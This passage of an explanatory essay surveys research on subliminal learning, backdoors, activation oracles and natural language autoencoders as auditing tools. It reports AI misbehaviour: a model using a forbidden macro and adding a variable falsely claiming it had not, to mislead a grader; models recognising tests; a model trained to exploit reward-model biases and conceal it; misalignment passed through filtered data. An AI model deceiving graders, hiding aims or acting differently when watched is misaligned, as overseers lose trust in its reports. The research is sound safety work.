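4. Train a student. They fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the numbers, then asked it about its favourite animal.

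The student named owls much more often than the original model did. It also named them more often than a student trained on numbers from a copy of the model with no owl prompt, so training on numbers alone does not explain the change. The effect also appeared for several other animals and for trees, and when the teacher wrote code or step-by-step mathematical reasoning instead of numbers.

Later experiments found that the effect can be strong but varies. Hadley and Gultepe (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, trained students on 30,000 lists for each of about eight animals. Their 8-billion-parameter Llama students named the teacher's animal almost 100% of the time, while the smaller Gemma students shifted less. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that, of three models, Qwen was the most affected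 and Ministral hardly changed. According to *Subliminal Steering* (2026), the effect does not occur reliably for all biases, models and training choices.

A love of owls is harmless, but Cloud and colleagues repeated the experiment with a misaligned teacher that gave malicious answers to ordinary questions. They also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers were more likely to give unethical and dangerous answers. In another version, the teacher wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only reasoning that was correct and showed no misalignment. The student still became misaligned, whereas students of well-behaved teachers did not.

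The researchers then tried to find the trait in the data. They asked language models to classify the lists, which is essentially how a question-based embedding gets its answers. They also put many examples into a model's context to see whether it would pick up the pattern without training, and read many examples themselves. None of these methods detected the traits reliably. Cloud says in Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning* that even the model that wrote the numbers did no better than chance at telling which ones went with a trait.

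Merve Hickok of the Center for AI and Digital Policy suspects, in the same article, that some meaningful references to the traits may have survived the filter. The best evidence against this is that numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano passed the trait to students based on the same model, but not to students based on Qwen2.5. If the lists had contained hints about owls that any model could understand, a Qwen student should have learned from them too. Traits did pass between GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, probably because OpenAI had trained both from the same saved version of a model.

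### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, one sufficiently small training step on any output of the teacher moves the student toward the teacher, whatever the input was. A short calculation for a simple case shows why.

Let the student's weights be θ₀ and the teacher's be θ₀ + δ, where δ is the small change that gave the teacher its trait. Let J be the matrix that describes how the outputs for some input change when the weights change slightly. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about Jδ. One small step of gradient descent on the squared difference changes the student's weights by ηJᵀJδ, where η is a small positive number. To see whether this step points toward the teacher, take its dot product with δ:

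δ · (ηJᵀJδ) = η‖Jδ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length cannot be negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. This is true even if the input is a list of numbers and δ is about owls. A student with different starting weights has a different matrix, J′, so the product is no longer necessarily a squared length and can be negative.

The theorem doesn't predict how large the effect will be or which traits will pass to the student. It also assumes the teacher's trait comes from a change to its weights, but the owl-loving teacher had the same weights as the student and differed only in its prompt. The theorem therefore applies more directly to fine-tuned teachers than to prompted ones.

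Cloud and colleagues found the same effect in a small network for MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The student was trained only to copy the teacher's outputs that don't stand for digits, on inputs that contained no digits, but it still learned to recognize digits.

Later work has loosened the requirement that teacher and student share starting weights. In a similar MNIST experiment, *Learning Through Noise* (Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues, 2026) found that the starting weights do not need to match closely, as long as the two models' output heads, the parts that produce the final outputs, are compatible. The peer-reviewed account of subliminal learning, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* (*Nature*, 2026), allows the base models to be either the same or "behaviourally matched". *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026)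 reports transfer between small Pythia models that differed in both their starting weights and the order of their training data. Traits also passed in both directions between Pythia models of different sizes, which cannot share starting weights.

### Accidental structure or faint meaning

It matters to an auditor whether the numbers hold a weak but meaningful clue or only side effects of one network's weights. A cat-loving teacher might write more nines because cats are said to have nine lives, and a better set of questions could in principle catch that clue. If the link between cats and certain numbers is instead an accident of the weights, the auditor has no sensible question to ask about it.

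Hadley and Gultepe tested this by adding random noise to a model's weights and using the same noisy copy as both teacher and student. Noise should weaken the transfer if meaningful associations carry the trait, because it obscures them, and strengthen it if accidental connections do, because it creates more of them. Over ten repetitions, the average change in preference grew by a factor of 1.9 in Gemma and 1.3 in Llama.

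The result favours accidental structure. It also fits two earlier findings, cited by Hadley and Gultepe, that shuffling the numbers in each list or paraphrasing the data destroys the signal. A meaningful clue such as extra nines would survive shuffling. But the experiment shows only that noise can strengthen the effect in two fairly small models, and Hadley and Gultepe acknowledge that noise may not drive the effect in unaltered models.

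Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, offer a simpler mechanism. A steering vector is a fixed list of numbers that researchers add to a model's activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues measured how the owl prompt, or one like it, shifts the teacher's activations on average, and treated that shift as a steering vector. When they removed this vector from the teacher's activations while the teacher was writing numbers, the students learned almost nothing of the trait. When they removed the prompt and added the vector, the students learned the trait. Training shifted the students' activations in nearly the same direction, and undoing that shift removed more than half of the new behaviour.

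On this account, the vector has a meaning even if its effects on a list of numbers have none. Pushing a model toward owls also shifts its choice of digits, in a way that depends partly on the model. A student built on the same model can best imitate those digits by learning the same push, and it thereby picks up the preference for owls. The account also predicts which traits will pass. In Qwen, preferences for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs did not pass to students, and these were the four animals whose vectors failed to change the original model's stated preference.

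The two studies' findings conflict for teachers that get their trait from a prompt. Hadley and Gultepe found that students of such teachers did not behave as if they had learned a steering vector, and that a vector trained directly on the teachers' numbers did not reliably pass on the trait. The studies used mostly different models and derived their vectors from different prompts, which may explain part of the conflict. Blank and colleagues also saw subliminal learning only with low-rank training, a form of fine-tuning that restricts how the weights can change.

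### Whether the signal belongs to the gap at all

Subliminal learning is an awkward example for comparing questions with embeddings. If a trait exists in a list of numbers only relative to one model's weights, a general text embedding from another network may miss it just as the questions do. The residual gap for that trait would then be zero, and we could not use the owl experiments to judge whether AnglE's lead over question sets includes anything dangerous.

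Several results support this objection. In *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, a simple classifier trained to separate a panda-loving teacher's lists from a control teacher's reached an AUC of 0.53. AUC is the probability that the classifier ranks a random list from the panda-loving teacher above a random list from the control teacher, so 0.5 is chance.

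Even the activations of the right model may show nothing. Hadley and Gultepe ran 512 examples from a steered teacher and 512 control examples through the original model, and the difference in average activations was unrelated to the teacher's steering vector. They had more success with gradients, which indicate how training on the data would push the activations. The gradients pointed clearly toward the right animal in Gemma and more weakly in Llama. When the teacher was prompted instead of steered, neither activations nor gradients revealed the animal. Hadley and Gultepe say they probably would not have recognized the signal in the gradients without already knowing which directions to compare them with.

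An experiment with no teacher model takes the objection furthest. Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, filled about 20,000 replies with numbers from a random number generator. They estimated how training on each number would change a small Llama model's favourite animal, then trained the model on all but the 27% of numbers that pushed hardest against elephants. The share of answers naming elephants rose from 17% to 80%. Leaving out a random 27% instead hardly changed the share.

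An embedding of those lists could not contain anything about elephants, because nothing about elephants went into them. Long and Paulo had used the model itself to work out which numbers counted, and that choice produced the preference. The numbers that worked best differed between models, and even between versions of one model that differed only in random starting point and data order. Long and Paulo call the work preliminary and do not know why the method works.

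Subliminal learning shows that a text can change a model's behaviour without having any property that a reader would think to ask about. But the objection is correct that this does not link the advantage of general text embeddings over questions to safety.

### What a base model can read and a questioned model cannot

Besides asking questions or using a general text embedding, auditors can usually have language models, including models related to the one they are auditing, process a text without answering questions about it. *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss* (Amram, 2026) shows that this makes a large difference.

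Amram gave a 7-billion-parameter Olmo model a system prompt saying that the model secretly wanted to harm the user but had no opportunity, and should therefore act helpful, harmless and honest. The model answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do when a cashier gives too much change. Filters removed answers that contained suspicious words or that a second model flagged as harmful or unusual. The remaining advice looked ordinary, and Amram could see no hidden intention in it.

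To detect the intention, Amram used Olmo's base model, the version that has only learned to predict text and has not yet had training as an assistant. The base model saw each answer after a short introduction describing either an assistant with a secret wish to harm or an ordinary assistant. The score for an answer x is

Λ(x) = log P(x | harmful introduction) − log P(x | ordinary introduction)

A positive score means that the base model assigns a higher probability to the answer if it comes from the harmful assistant. Amram added up the scores of 30 answers. For comparison, Amram also gave both system prompts to GPT-4.1 and to the Olmo model that had written the answers, asked them to pick the one used for each answer, and added up their confidence in the same way. The table gives the resulting AUCs.

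| Hidden prompts to tell apart | Responses | Base model's probabilities | Better of the two questioned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret harm or no prompt | text | 0.94 | 0.48 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | text | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Secret harm or secret friendship | numbers | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Loves owls or loves trains | text | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| Loves owls or loves trains | numbers | 0.96 | 0.68 |
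| Loves owls or loves eagles | numbers | 0.84 | 0.77 |

The first row is the closest this literature comes to a residual that matters for safety. The answers contained information about a hidden wish to harm, which a language model's probabilities revealed but a direct question to a capable model did not. A base model from a different family, Qwen, could also separate the same Olmo answers, with an AUC of 0.82. Evidently, a signal can be too weak or too model-specific to change another model's behaviour through training and still be readable by that model.

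Combining scores from many responses is essential for detecting a faint signal. For owls and trains, a single list of numbers gave an AUC of 0.62. If the scores of separate lists are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, the separation between the two groups grows with the square root of the number of lists. The AUC would then rise to about 0.95 for 30 lists, close to the 0.96 that Amram measured. By the same rule, if the panda classifier's 0.53 reflects a real difference, it would rise to about 0.66 for 30 lists and 0.99 for 1,000. A near-chance result on single texts therefore doesn't rule out a faint signal spread across a whole dataset.

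In one of Amram's comparisons, between number lists from an owl-loving model and lists from a model with no prompt, the base model had an AUC of 0.70, and the two questioned models had AUCs of 0.02 and 0.21. An AUC of 0.02 means that the questioned model ranked the two sources the wrong way round almost every time. Its answers therefore contained the information, and a predictor fitted on labelled examples could have reversed them and beaten the base model. But an auditor with no labels would have believed the wrong answers.

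Amram's method is limited in practice because it needs a list of suspicions to compare. A vague introduction saying only that the assistant had a hidden intention also separated the owl-lover's answers from ordinary ones, so it mostly detected that the model had received some system prompt. When Amram offered six possible prompts at once, the base model picked the right one from 30 answers 56% of the time, compared with 17% for guessing. The intentions came from prompts, while a real hidden aim would probably come from training and may be harder to find. Amram asked the questioned models only which prompt lay behind an answer. The owl-lover used the word "I" in 56% of its answers to the dilemmas, compared with 4% for the model without a prompt, so a question about first-person wording might have worked where a question about owls did not.

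### Looking at the student instead of the data

Preference data, which consist of pairs of better and worse answers, can have hidden effects on many models. In *Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (2026) select ordinary examples from an existing dataset according to how a system prompt changes a model's probabilities for them. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) reports that training on such selections made several different student models more sycophantic or more misaligned. The shared-weights objection is much weaker here because the effect does not depend on one model.

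The same study offers a partial remedy called SALVE, which searches for the system prompt that would best explain a dataset. It detected the hidden traits in the selected data and almost always returned generic prompts for randomly chosen data. A hidden signal can therefore sometimes be put into words, though SALVE found those words through optimization rather than by asking a model about the data. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents another method, STIFLE, which identified subliminal traits and stopped them from passing to student models without harming performance on the intended task.

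An auditor can also test the student after training. Asking for its favourite animal will reveal a learned preference for owls, and if Blank and colleagues are right, its activations have shifted in a meaningful direction. Questions can then recover information that was unreadable in the numbers. This is less reassuring for misalignment, because a model may behave well whenever it is evaluated. Cloud and colleagues conclude that safety evaluations need to examine more than behaviour.

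*Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning* (2026) finds that when to look for a trait depends on where in the model it is stored. A preference for a particular word may be impossible to screen for before training, but an auditor can find it in the finished model's outputs and remove it. The paper's audits of the finished model all failed to detect a broader behaviour that was stored in the body of the network and not tied to any single word.

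## Whether the missing content cannot be asked about or has only not been asked about

Someone who holds the nuisance view can argue that a better question or a better answerer will recover anything in the residual that matters, much as asking the student for its favourite animal reveals its preference for owls. A defender of the safety view can reply that part of the residual may never be recoverable, however many questions the auditor adds.

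When a question fails to recover some content, the activation may not contain that content, or a better answerer might have found it. Establishing a blind spot therefore requires showing that the content is in the activation, usually with a probe, and giving a reason to think that better answerers would fail too.

### Asking questions about an activation

An activation oracle is a language model that takes another model's activations as input and answers plain-language questions about them. Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, made theirs by fine-tuning a copy of the model under study. The oracle's prompt contains a row of placeholder tokens followed by a question, such as whether a sentence is positive. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add one activation v from the other model to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

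h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

The scaling makes the added vector exactly as long as h, whichever layer it came from.

The oracle trained on about a million examples of three tasks: answering questions about system prompts, answering yes/no questions from seven classification datasets, and predicting up to 20 tokens before or after the passage that the activations came from. Karvonen and colleagues then tested it on information that did not appear in any text. In one test, each of 20 models had learned to give hints about a secret word without saying it. The oracle named the word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method of reading a model's internals. In another, the researchers fine-tuned models on biographies of invented people and then showed them only a name. For open-weight models, the oracle answered questions such as what the person's favourite food was with about 14% accuracy,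 compared with 5% without oracle training.

Questions can therefore reach some knowledge that exists only in a model's weights, but the answers depend heavily on the wording. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, also trained oracles and found that simple rewordings raised or lowered the oracles' scores by about 10 points. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) reports a larger swing in a test that changed only the question. The activations came from 16 responses in which a model recommended walking, and they covered the words that stated the recommendation.

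| Question to the oracle | Correct answers out of 16 |
|---|---|
| What answer is this model going to give? | 2 |
| What is the model recommending? | 7 |
| Is the model going to say walk or drive? | 11 |

The two correct answers in the first row can't mean that the activations lacked the recommendation, since the second question recovered it much more often. The third result is less impressive than it looks, because guessing between two options would give eight correct answers on average, and 11 or more about one time in ten.

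An oracle can also have the right information and still give the wrong answer. *Building Better Activation Oracles* (Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues, 2026) reports that some oracles tend to answer no whatever the question is. On a test for sycophancy, one oracle scored 0.50 in accuracy, which is chance, but ranking the cases by how strongly it leaned toward yes gave an AUC of 0.83. An auditor who read only the answers would have concluded that the activations revealed nothing about sycophancy.

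Oracles also invent things with confidence. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) gave an oracle the activations of a model working on a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan. The oracle answered that the model was considering how many eggs two hens had laid. Of 77 answers on a range of problems, 49% were too generic to be useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw similar inventions from their own oracles, including a story about a memorable brand name in reply to a question about electronic locks. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) found that an oracle's stated confidence barely predicts whether its answer is right.

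An oracle's correct answers can also mislead. Much of its training consists of predicting nearby words, so it may reconstruct the surrounding text and answer from that, a shortcut researchers call text inversion. Jakkli and colleagues tested for this with problems that lacked a necessary fact, such as the dimensions of a swimming pool. They made the model write the same neutral words it had written for the complete problem, then asked the oracle whether the model was missing information. The oracle gave the same verdict for both versions in 53 of 54 cases. This shows that the oracle was relying on the words, but it doesn't show whether the activations registered the missing fact at that point.

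### How training changes what an answerer can report

Better training reduces some of these failures. Bauer and colleagues wrote more specific practice questions, took activations from several layers at once, and used text that the model under study had written. These changes raised the score from 0.244 to 0.435 on a benchmark where 0 is chance. They also reduced invented answers by asking each question ten times and keeping an answer only if at least eight of the ten agreed. On a secret-word test, this raised the share of correct answers from 46.6% to 94.3% of those kept, but it kept an answer in only 19.4% of cases. Out of every 100 cases, the auditor therefore gets about 18 correct words instead of 47.

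Training can also create a blind spot. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, fine-tuned models to conceal one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained an oracle on each model's activations. In the clearest case, oracles trained on models with the same secret named the concealed word only 35% of the time, compared with 71% for oracles trained on models with a different secret and 94% for an oracle trained on the original, unmodified model.

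A linear probe could still find the word inside the oracle that failed to say it. The oracle may have learned to ignore the word because its trace was in every training example and so never helped to tell one answer from another. If so, the danger for auditors is considerable, because an oracle could for the same reason learn to ignore a trait that affects everything a model does. The other oracles showed that the content was easy to put into words, but an auditor with only the 35% oracle might have wrongly concluded that language could not express it.

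### Describing an activation without asking anything

An oracle reports only on what someone thought to ask. A natural language autoencoder, or NLA, does without the question. The NLA of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, published in May 2026, consists of two models, both of which start as copies of the model under study. The first, the describer, receives an activation h in place of one token in a fixed prompt and writes a description z, made up of four or five short snippets. The second, the reconstructor, is cut off after the layer that h came from. It sees only the description and must turn it back into a vector, R(z). Both models train to reduce the average squared distance between the original and the rebuilt activation:

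L = E‖h − R(z)‖²

The researchers scale activations to length 1 first, so the loss depends on the direction of the vector and not on its size.

Plain copies of the model can't do this, because a language model hasn't been trained on activations in place of words, so the describer writes nonsense at first. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads a passage and lists the information a language model would most need to predict the next words. The describer learns to produce that list from the activation at the end of the passage, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the list.

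In the reinforcement learning stage that follows, the describer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and each earns a higher reward the closer the reconstructor gets to the original. Over many rounds, the describer becomes more likely to write descriptions that allow close reconstruction. The reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary regression. The loss does not require readable English, and in some early runs without the warm start, the text became garbled even as reconstruction improved. The researchers therefore also penalize the describer for drifting too far from its initial style. The finished NLAs reach an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so open descriptions leave a residual too.

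An NLA's description of an activation depends on what helps to rebuild that activation, not on what an auditor already suspects. An NLA can therefore show whether activations contain important things that nobody thought to ask about.

### What the descriptions turned up

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran an NLA on a conversation in which the model answered in Russian after a prompt that mentioned vodka. The NLA's descriptions referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". In five conversations, each with a switch to a different language, the descriptions mentioned that language long before the model used it and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

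The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user was not a native English speaker. This led the researchers to suspect that the training data contained prompts translated into English but paired with answers still in the original language, and when they searched the data, they found such pairs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say it's hard to imagine what question would have led them there. Once they had the idea, though, anyone could have asked an oracle what the model had inferred about the user's native language, so the difficulty was in thinking of the question.

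In another case, Claude Mythos Preview was told during a training run to complete a task without macros. It used a macro anyway and added a variable to its code stating that it had not. Its written output gave no reason for this, but the NLA's descriptions referred to a grader and presented the variable as a way to mislead it.

To test whether such descriptions reflect something the model acts on, the researchers built a toy version. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt indicated that even numbers would earn a reward. The model usually gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the NLA's description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two vectors to the model's activation. The model then gave odd numbers much more often. In *Natural Language Autoencoders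 Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) accept that the state influences the choice but argue that it need not be a belief about rewards, because a mere representation of the instructions would respond to the same edit in the same way.

The largest set of results concerns whether a model treats a situation as a test. Companies judge a model's safety partly by how it behaves in staged scenarios, which are less informative if the model recognizes them as staged. In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), Fraser-Taliente and colleagues described the activations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses in each transcript and counted the transcript as test-aware if any description referred to a test. More than 5% of transcripts were test-aware in 10 of 16 evaluations, and in 7 of those 10 the model never said that it might be in a test. The rate was 16% in a test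 of destructive actions while coding and 26% on a standard set of programming problems, compared with under 1% in real conversations on claude.ai.

The comparison with real conversations is essential because a single mention of a test in 50 descriptions is enough to count a transcript as test-aware. If one description in 1,000 mentioned a test for no good reason, almost 5% of transcripts would be counted. As the researchers expected, the measure rose when they pushed the model's activations toward test awareness and fell when they pushed them away from it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged in all 11 evaluations they tried.

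Šekrst and Geld object that none of these checks shows that the model believes it is being tested, because a state that responded only to artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would have passed them all. The objection limits what the auditor can conclude about the model's beliefs, but the finding still matters. If a model's internal state differs between tests and real use, its behaviour may differ too, even if that state is not a belief.

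The descriptions also missed test awareness that was certainly there. In a scenario that tempts the model to blackmail an engineer, Opus 4.6 stated a suspicion of being tested more often than the NLA measure detected one. This is partly because the 50 sampled tokens are a small part of a long response, but even descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion did not mention it.

These cases partly support the view that auditors just haven't asked about the missing content yet. The NLA found content that no one had asked about, and in each case an auditor could now write the question. But a tool that produces words can only find content that can be put into words, so its successes don't show whether there is also content that can't be.

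### An audit of a model with a planted aim

The planted-aim audit is a harder test because the model had learned to hide something. Researchers first trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about a made-up Oxford study. The study listed 52 supposed biases of reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes with chocolate. The researchers then trained the model to exploit 47 of these biases and to conceal that it was doing so. An AI agent had to work out why the model behaved oddly. Listing the odd habits was not enough to succeed; the agent had to discover that the model was knowingly exploiting errors in reward models.

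Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA succeeded 12% to 15% of the time without access to the training data, while agents without one succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. One of those tools was a sparse autoencoder, which breaks an activation down into a small number of learned features that people or models then name. The autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected all the habits. In a typical successful run with the NLA, the agent asked for a recipe, saw that it included chocolate, and read descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models.

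The NLA was trained only on general text, which contained none of the fake documents. But its two models started as copies of the model under audit, so their weights already reflected those documents. Bersia and Gaintseva's results suggest that this similarity can make a reader miss what it should report. That didn't happen here, perhaps because an NLA has to reconstruct the whole activation, which makes it harder to leave part of it out, but no experiment has isolated the reason.

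The outcome depended on the layer. The successful NLA described activations from just before the middle of the model. Descriptions from NLAs trained on activations about two-thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual biases but never the idea of reward models. An auditor with only the later-layer NLAs could easily have concluded that the model had no overall aim, or that the aim could not be put into words.

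Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, found a similar dependence in Qwen3-8B. For six concealed words, an NLA trained on layer 24 was more likely to reveal the word when given an activation from an early layer instead. Giving the describer activations from 28 layers at once also helped it recover these words.

The audit also showed that success depended heavily on thinking of the right question. Among the agents that could search the training data, those with only the early data, which contained the fake study, did better than those with all of it. The agents with all the data assumed that the fault lay in the later stages of training and mostly searched there. Those with only the early data often searched for "reward model" and found the documents almost immediately. The NLA gave these agents no advantage.

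### Knowledge that a model has but doesn't report

If an answer is wrong, the fault may lie with the model that answers and not with the question. Bazzani and Mossing's study, from November 2026, provides the best test of this. They chose three things that a text can reveal about its author without stating them:

- the age group of a blogger, from 901 posts
- the historical period of a prose excerpt, from 996 excerpts written between 1700 and 1920
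- the native language of someone writing in English, from 849 essays by speakers of nine languages

The researchers removed any text that stated or directly implied the answer. Qwen3-8B then guessed each property twice, once from the text itself and once from only NLA descriptions of its own activations at four to eight random points in the text. The researchers tried 32 wordings of the question, and Qwen was more accurate with the descriptions for almost all of them.

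This result seems strange at first because the activations came from Qwen's own reading of the text and could not contain more than the text did. Bazzani and Mossing's explanation is that a model learns to guess an author's background because this helps it predict the next word, but its later training as an assistant never teaches it to report the guess. If so, an answer to a yes/no question about the text would miss something the answering model had already inferred.

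The comparison has two weaknesses. Qwen received eight sampled descriptions for each point in the text, so the describer had many chances to mention something useful. The describer is also a language model whose warm start used lists written by the more capable Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it may have learned to draw conclusions that Qwen's activations only weakly supported.

Bazzani and Mossing also gave the texts to Claude Opus 4.8, with no descriptions and no access to activations, and it was far more accurate than Qwen. The clues were therefore in the text, and a capable enough model could find them when asked an ordinary question. For question-based embeddings, part of the residual gap comes from the model that answers the questions and should shrink as these models improve. The gap may not disappear, since Opus 4.8 was much worse at judging a blogger's age than at the other two tasks, perhaps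 because the texts don't reveal much about age.

*Structured but Silent* (2026) found a comparable gap when Llama 3.1 8B had to classify requests on three scales according to the abilities they call for. Probes on the model's activations got all three scales right for 94% of requests, while the model got 68% right when asked directly and given four worked examples. This doesn't prove that the model was unable to report the information, because a probe learns from labelled data exactly where the researchers draw the line between categories, and four examples may not make that clear.

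Better answerers help with texts, but content that exists only inside the model can't be handed to Opus 4.8 as a text can. Bazzani and Mossing give three reasons why a description of an activation may lack something useful. The activation may not contain it, the training may not reward mentioning it, or the describer may not have learned to mention it yet. If the describer hasn't learned yet, more training should help, and for concealed words it did through most of the run. If the training doesn't reward mentioning it, the reward has to change, because the description can improve as a reconstruction while becoming less useful to an auditor.

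### Backdoors and the limits of description

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise a fourth possibility, that the activation may contain some content in a form the model can't express. Their example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. A model might be unable to name its trigger even though researchers can find it by studying the model's internals. They call the concern speculative and say it hasn't been an obstacle in their audits so far.

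There is good evidence that models can't name their triggers when asked. In *From Poisoned to Aware*, Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025) told two backdoored models that they might contain a trigger and asked them to guess it. The researchers scored each guess from 0 to 1 by its overlap with the true trigger and took the best of many guesses. Both models scored 0. After extra training on reversed examples, which run from the bad behaviour back to the prompt, the models still scored only 0.02 and 0.042, even with 200 guesses.

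Shen and colleagues then rewarded the models for proposing triggers that worked. After a short period of training, the models suddenly began to name the right trigger, so at least nothing about the trigger prevented them from saying it. But each guess is tested on the model and the result is fed back, so the models may have found the trigger by trial and error without reading it from their own internal states. The researchers must also know what kind of bad behaviour to look for, which an auditor often doesn't.

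Other studies support the second half of the concern, that triggers leave traces researchers can detect without asking the model. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) found that triggers produce distinctive patterns in a model's attention and output probabilities. Qin, Hua and colleagues planted triggers based on a topic, such as fruit, in Llama 3.1 8B. They searched for vectors that set off the hidden behaviour, then compared those vectors with the named features of a sparse autoencoder. Their best method reliably recovered the topic in these toy settings.

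The most telling example is a harmless backdoor in Gaperon-8B, whose developers trained it to switch from English to French after a certain Latin phrase. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) traced the trigger's signal through the network. In the middle layers, the signal is at right angles to the direction that normally represents French, and language probes still classify the activation as English. An auditor using such a probe to check whether the model was about to write French would get the wrong answer until close to the end of the network.

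An auditor could add a check for even this signal to the list. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used sparse autoencoders to find features tied to the triggers in the same family of models. Removing those features suppressed the switch, and activating them caused it on ordinary prompts, mainly for French. Probes and sparse autoencoders can't show whether a describer could put the signal into words. *Evading Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Through Model Poisoning* (2026) reports a direct test on a backdoored model, in which NLA descriptions marked the coming answer as anomalous but never named the trigger.

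Secret words are much easier to recover than triggers. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) studied 12 models that had learned to conceal a word, and the descriptions stated the word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) subtracted the original model's activations from those of the fine-tuned model and described the difference. This revealed the word for most of their models, and the best positions to check came before the user's prompt.

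A likely reason for the contrast is that a model with a secret word carries it all the time, whereas a trigger can lie dormant in the weights. If the trigger isn't in the input, the activation may hold no trace of it, and then even the best describer could not find it there. This limit comes from looking at activations rather than from using language, so methods that work on the weights may do better. *Introspection Adapters* (2026) describes an add-on that is trained on many models with known planted behaviours and then gets a new model to state its own. Its success varies widely. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) tested it on eight fine-tuned models, including a control with nothing planted, and the rate of reports ranged from 0.00 to 1.00.

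### Experiments that could decide the matter

Failed questions alone cannot prove that no better question exists. Researchers could still show that one explanation is much more likely than the other. A harmless backdoor like Gaperon's would be a good test case because researchers know the right answer.

Researchers would first have to show that the activation contains the content. The backdoor's trigger is a phrase in the input, so a description might mention it merely by quoting the text. To rule this out, they could run the same text through the backdoored model and a clean copy. If a probe could distinguish the two models' activations on new texts, that would show that the activations carry more than the words. A useful description would also have to differ between the two models.

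The next step would be to vary the wording, the layer, the position in the text and the size of the model as widely as possible. The walking and driving test showed that each wording needs to be checked on content the oracle is known to be able to report. Researchers could also train an answerer on many known triggers and test it on triggers it had never seen. If it named the new ones, the missing content would count as not yet asked about. If every answerer stayed at chance while the probe remained accurate, and larger and better-trained answerers did no better, a blind spot would become the more likely explanation.

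An NLA allows a more direct test, because a person can write the description. Researchers would write a true sentence, such as "this Latin phrase is about to switch the output to French", give it to the reconstructor, and apply the probe to the rebuilt activation. If the probe detected the backdoor, words could express the content and the describer had failed to produce them. If no wording worked, even after training the reconstructor on similar sentences, it might not be possible to express the content in language.

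A negative result would need careful interpretation, because today's reconstructors are not very sensitive to detail. Denamganaï (2026) found in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* that a reconstructor barely distinguished a true description from a version with a single false claim. The researchers would therefore have to run the same test with ordinary facts, such as the language of the text, and confirm that a correct sentence about those facts does affect the rebuilt activation.

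## Whether the size of the gap says how much it matters

Both sides can use the size of the gap as evidence. Defenders of the nuisance view can argue that a description capturing nearly all of an activation leaves little room for anything harmful, while defenders of the safety view can argue that an auditor who is missing a third of the activation should be alarmed. Both sides assume that a larger gap contains more of what an auditor needs. NLAs allow a direct test of this assumption, because their developers report the size of the gap as a single number and other researchers have checked how useful the descriptions are.

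### What the number measures

Anthropic counts an explanation as good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction. Researchers measure this accuracy with the fraction of variance explained, or FVE. If h is an activation, R(z) is the vector rebuilt from its description z, and h̄ is the average activation, then

FVE = 1 − E‖h − R(z)‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

The denominator is the error of a system that always returns the average, whatever the description. The NLAs that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained reach 0.6 to 0.8, which leaves 20% to 40% of the variance undescribed.

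FVE weights each property of an activation by how much it varies, which may have little to do with how much the property matters. Suppose the layout of a text accounts for 30% of the variance and a sign that the user is a child accounts for 0.1%. A description that omits only the layout has an FVE of 0.7, and one that omits only the sign of a child has an FVE of 0.999. The second description is much worse for an auditor who is checking how a model treats children. Rare properties get even less weight, as with the hidden instruction in one text out of 10,000.

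Among the NLAs for three Claude models, the one for Opus 4.6 had the lowest FVE throughout training but did best on four of five tests of whether the descriptions reveal known facts. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues caution that differences between the three models make this comparison hard to interpret.

### Better reconstruction, less useful descriptions

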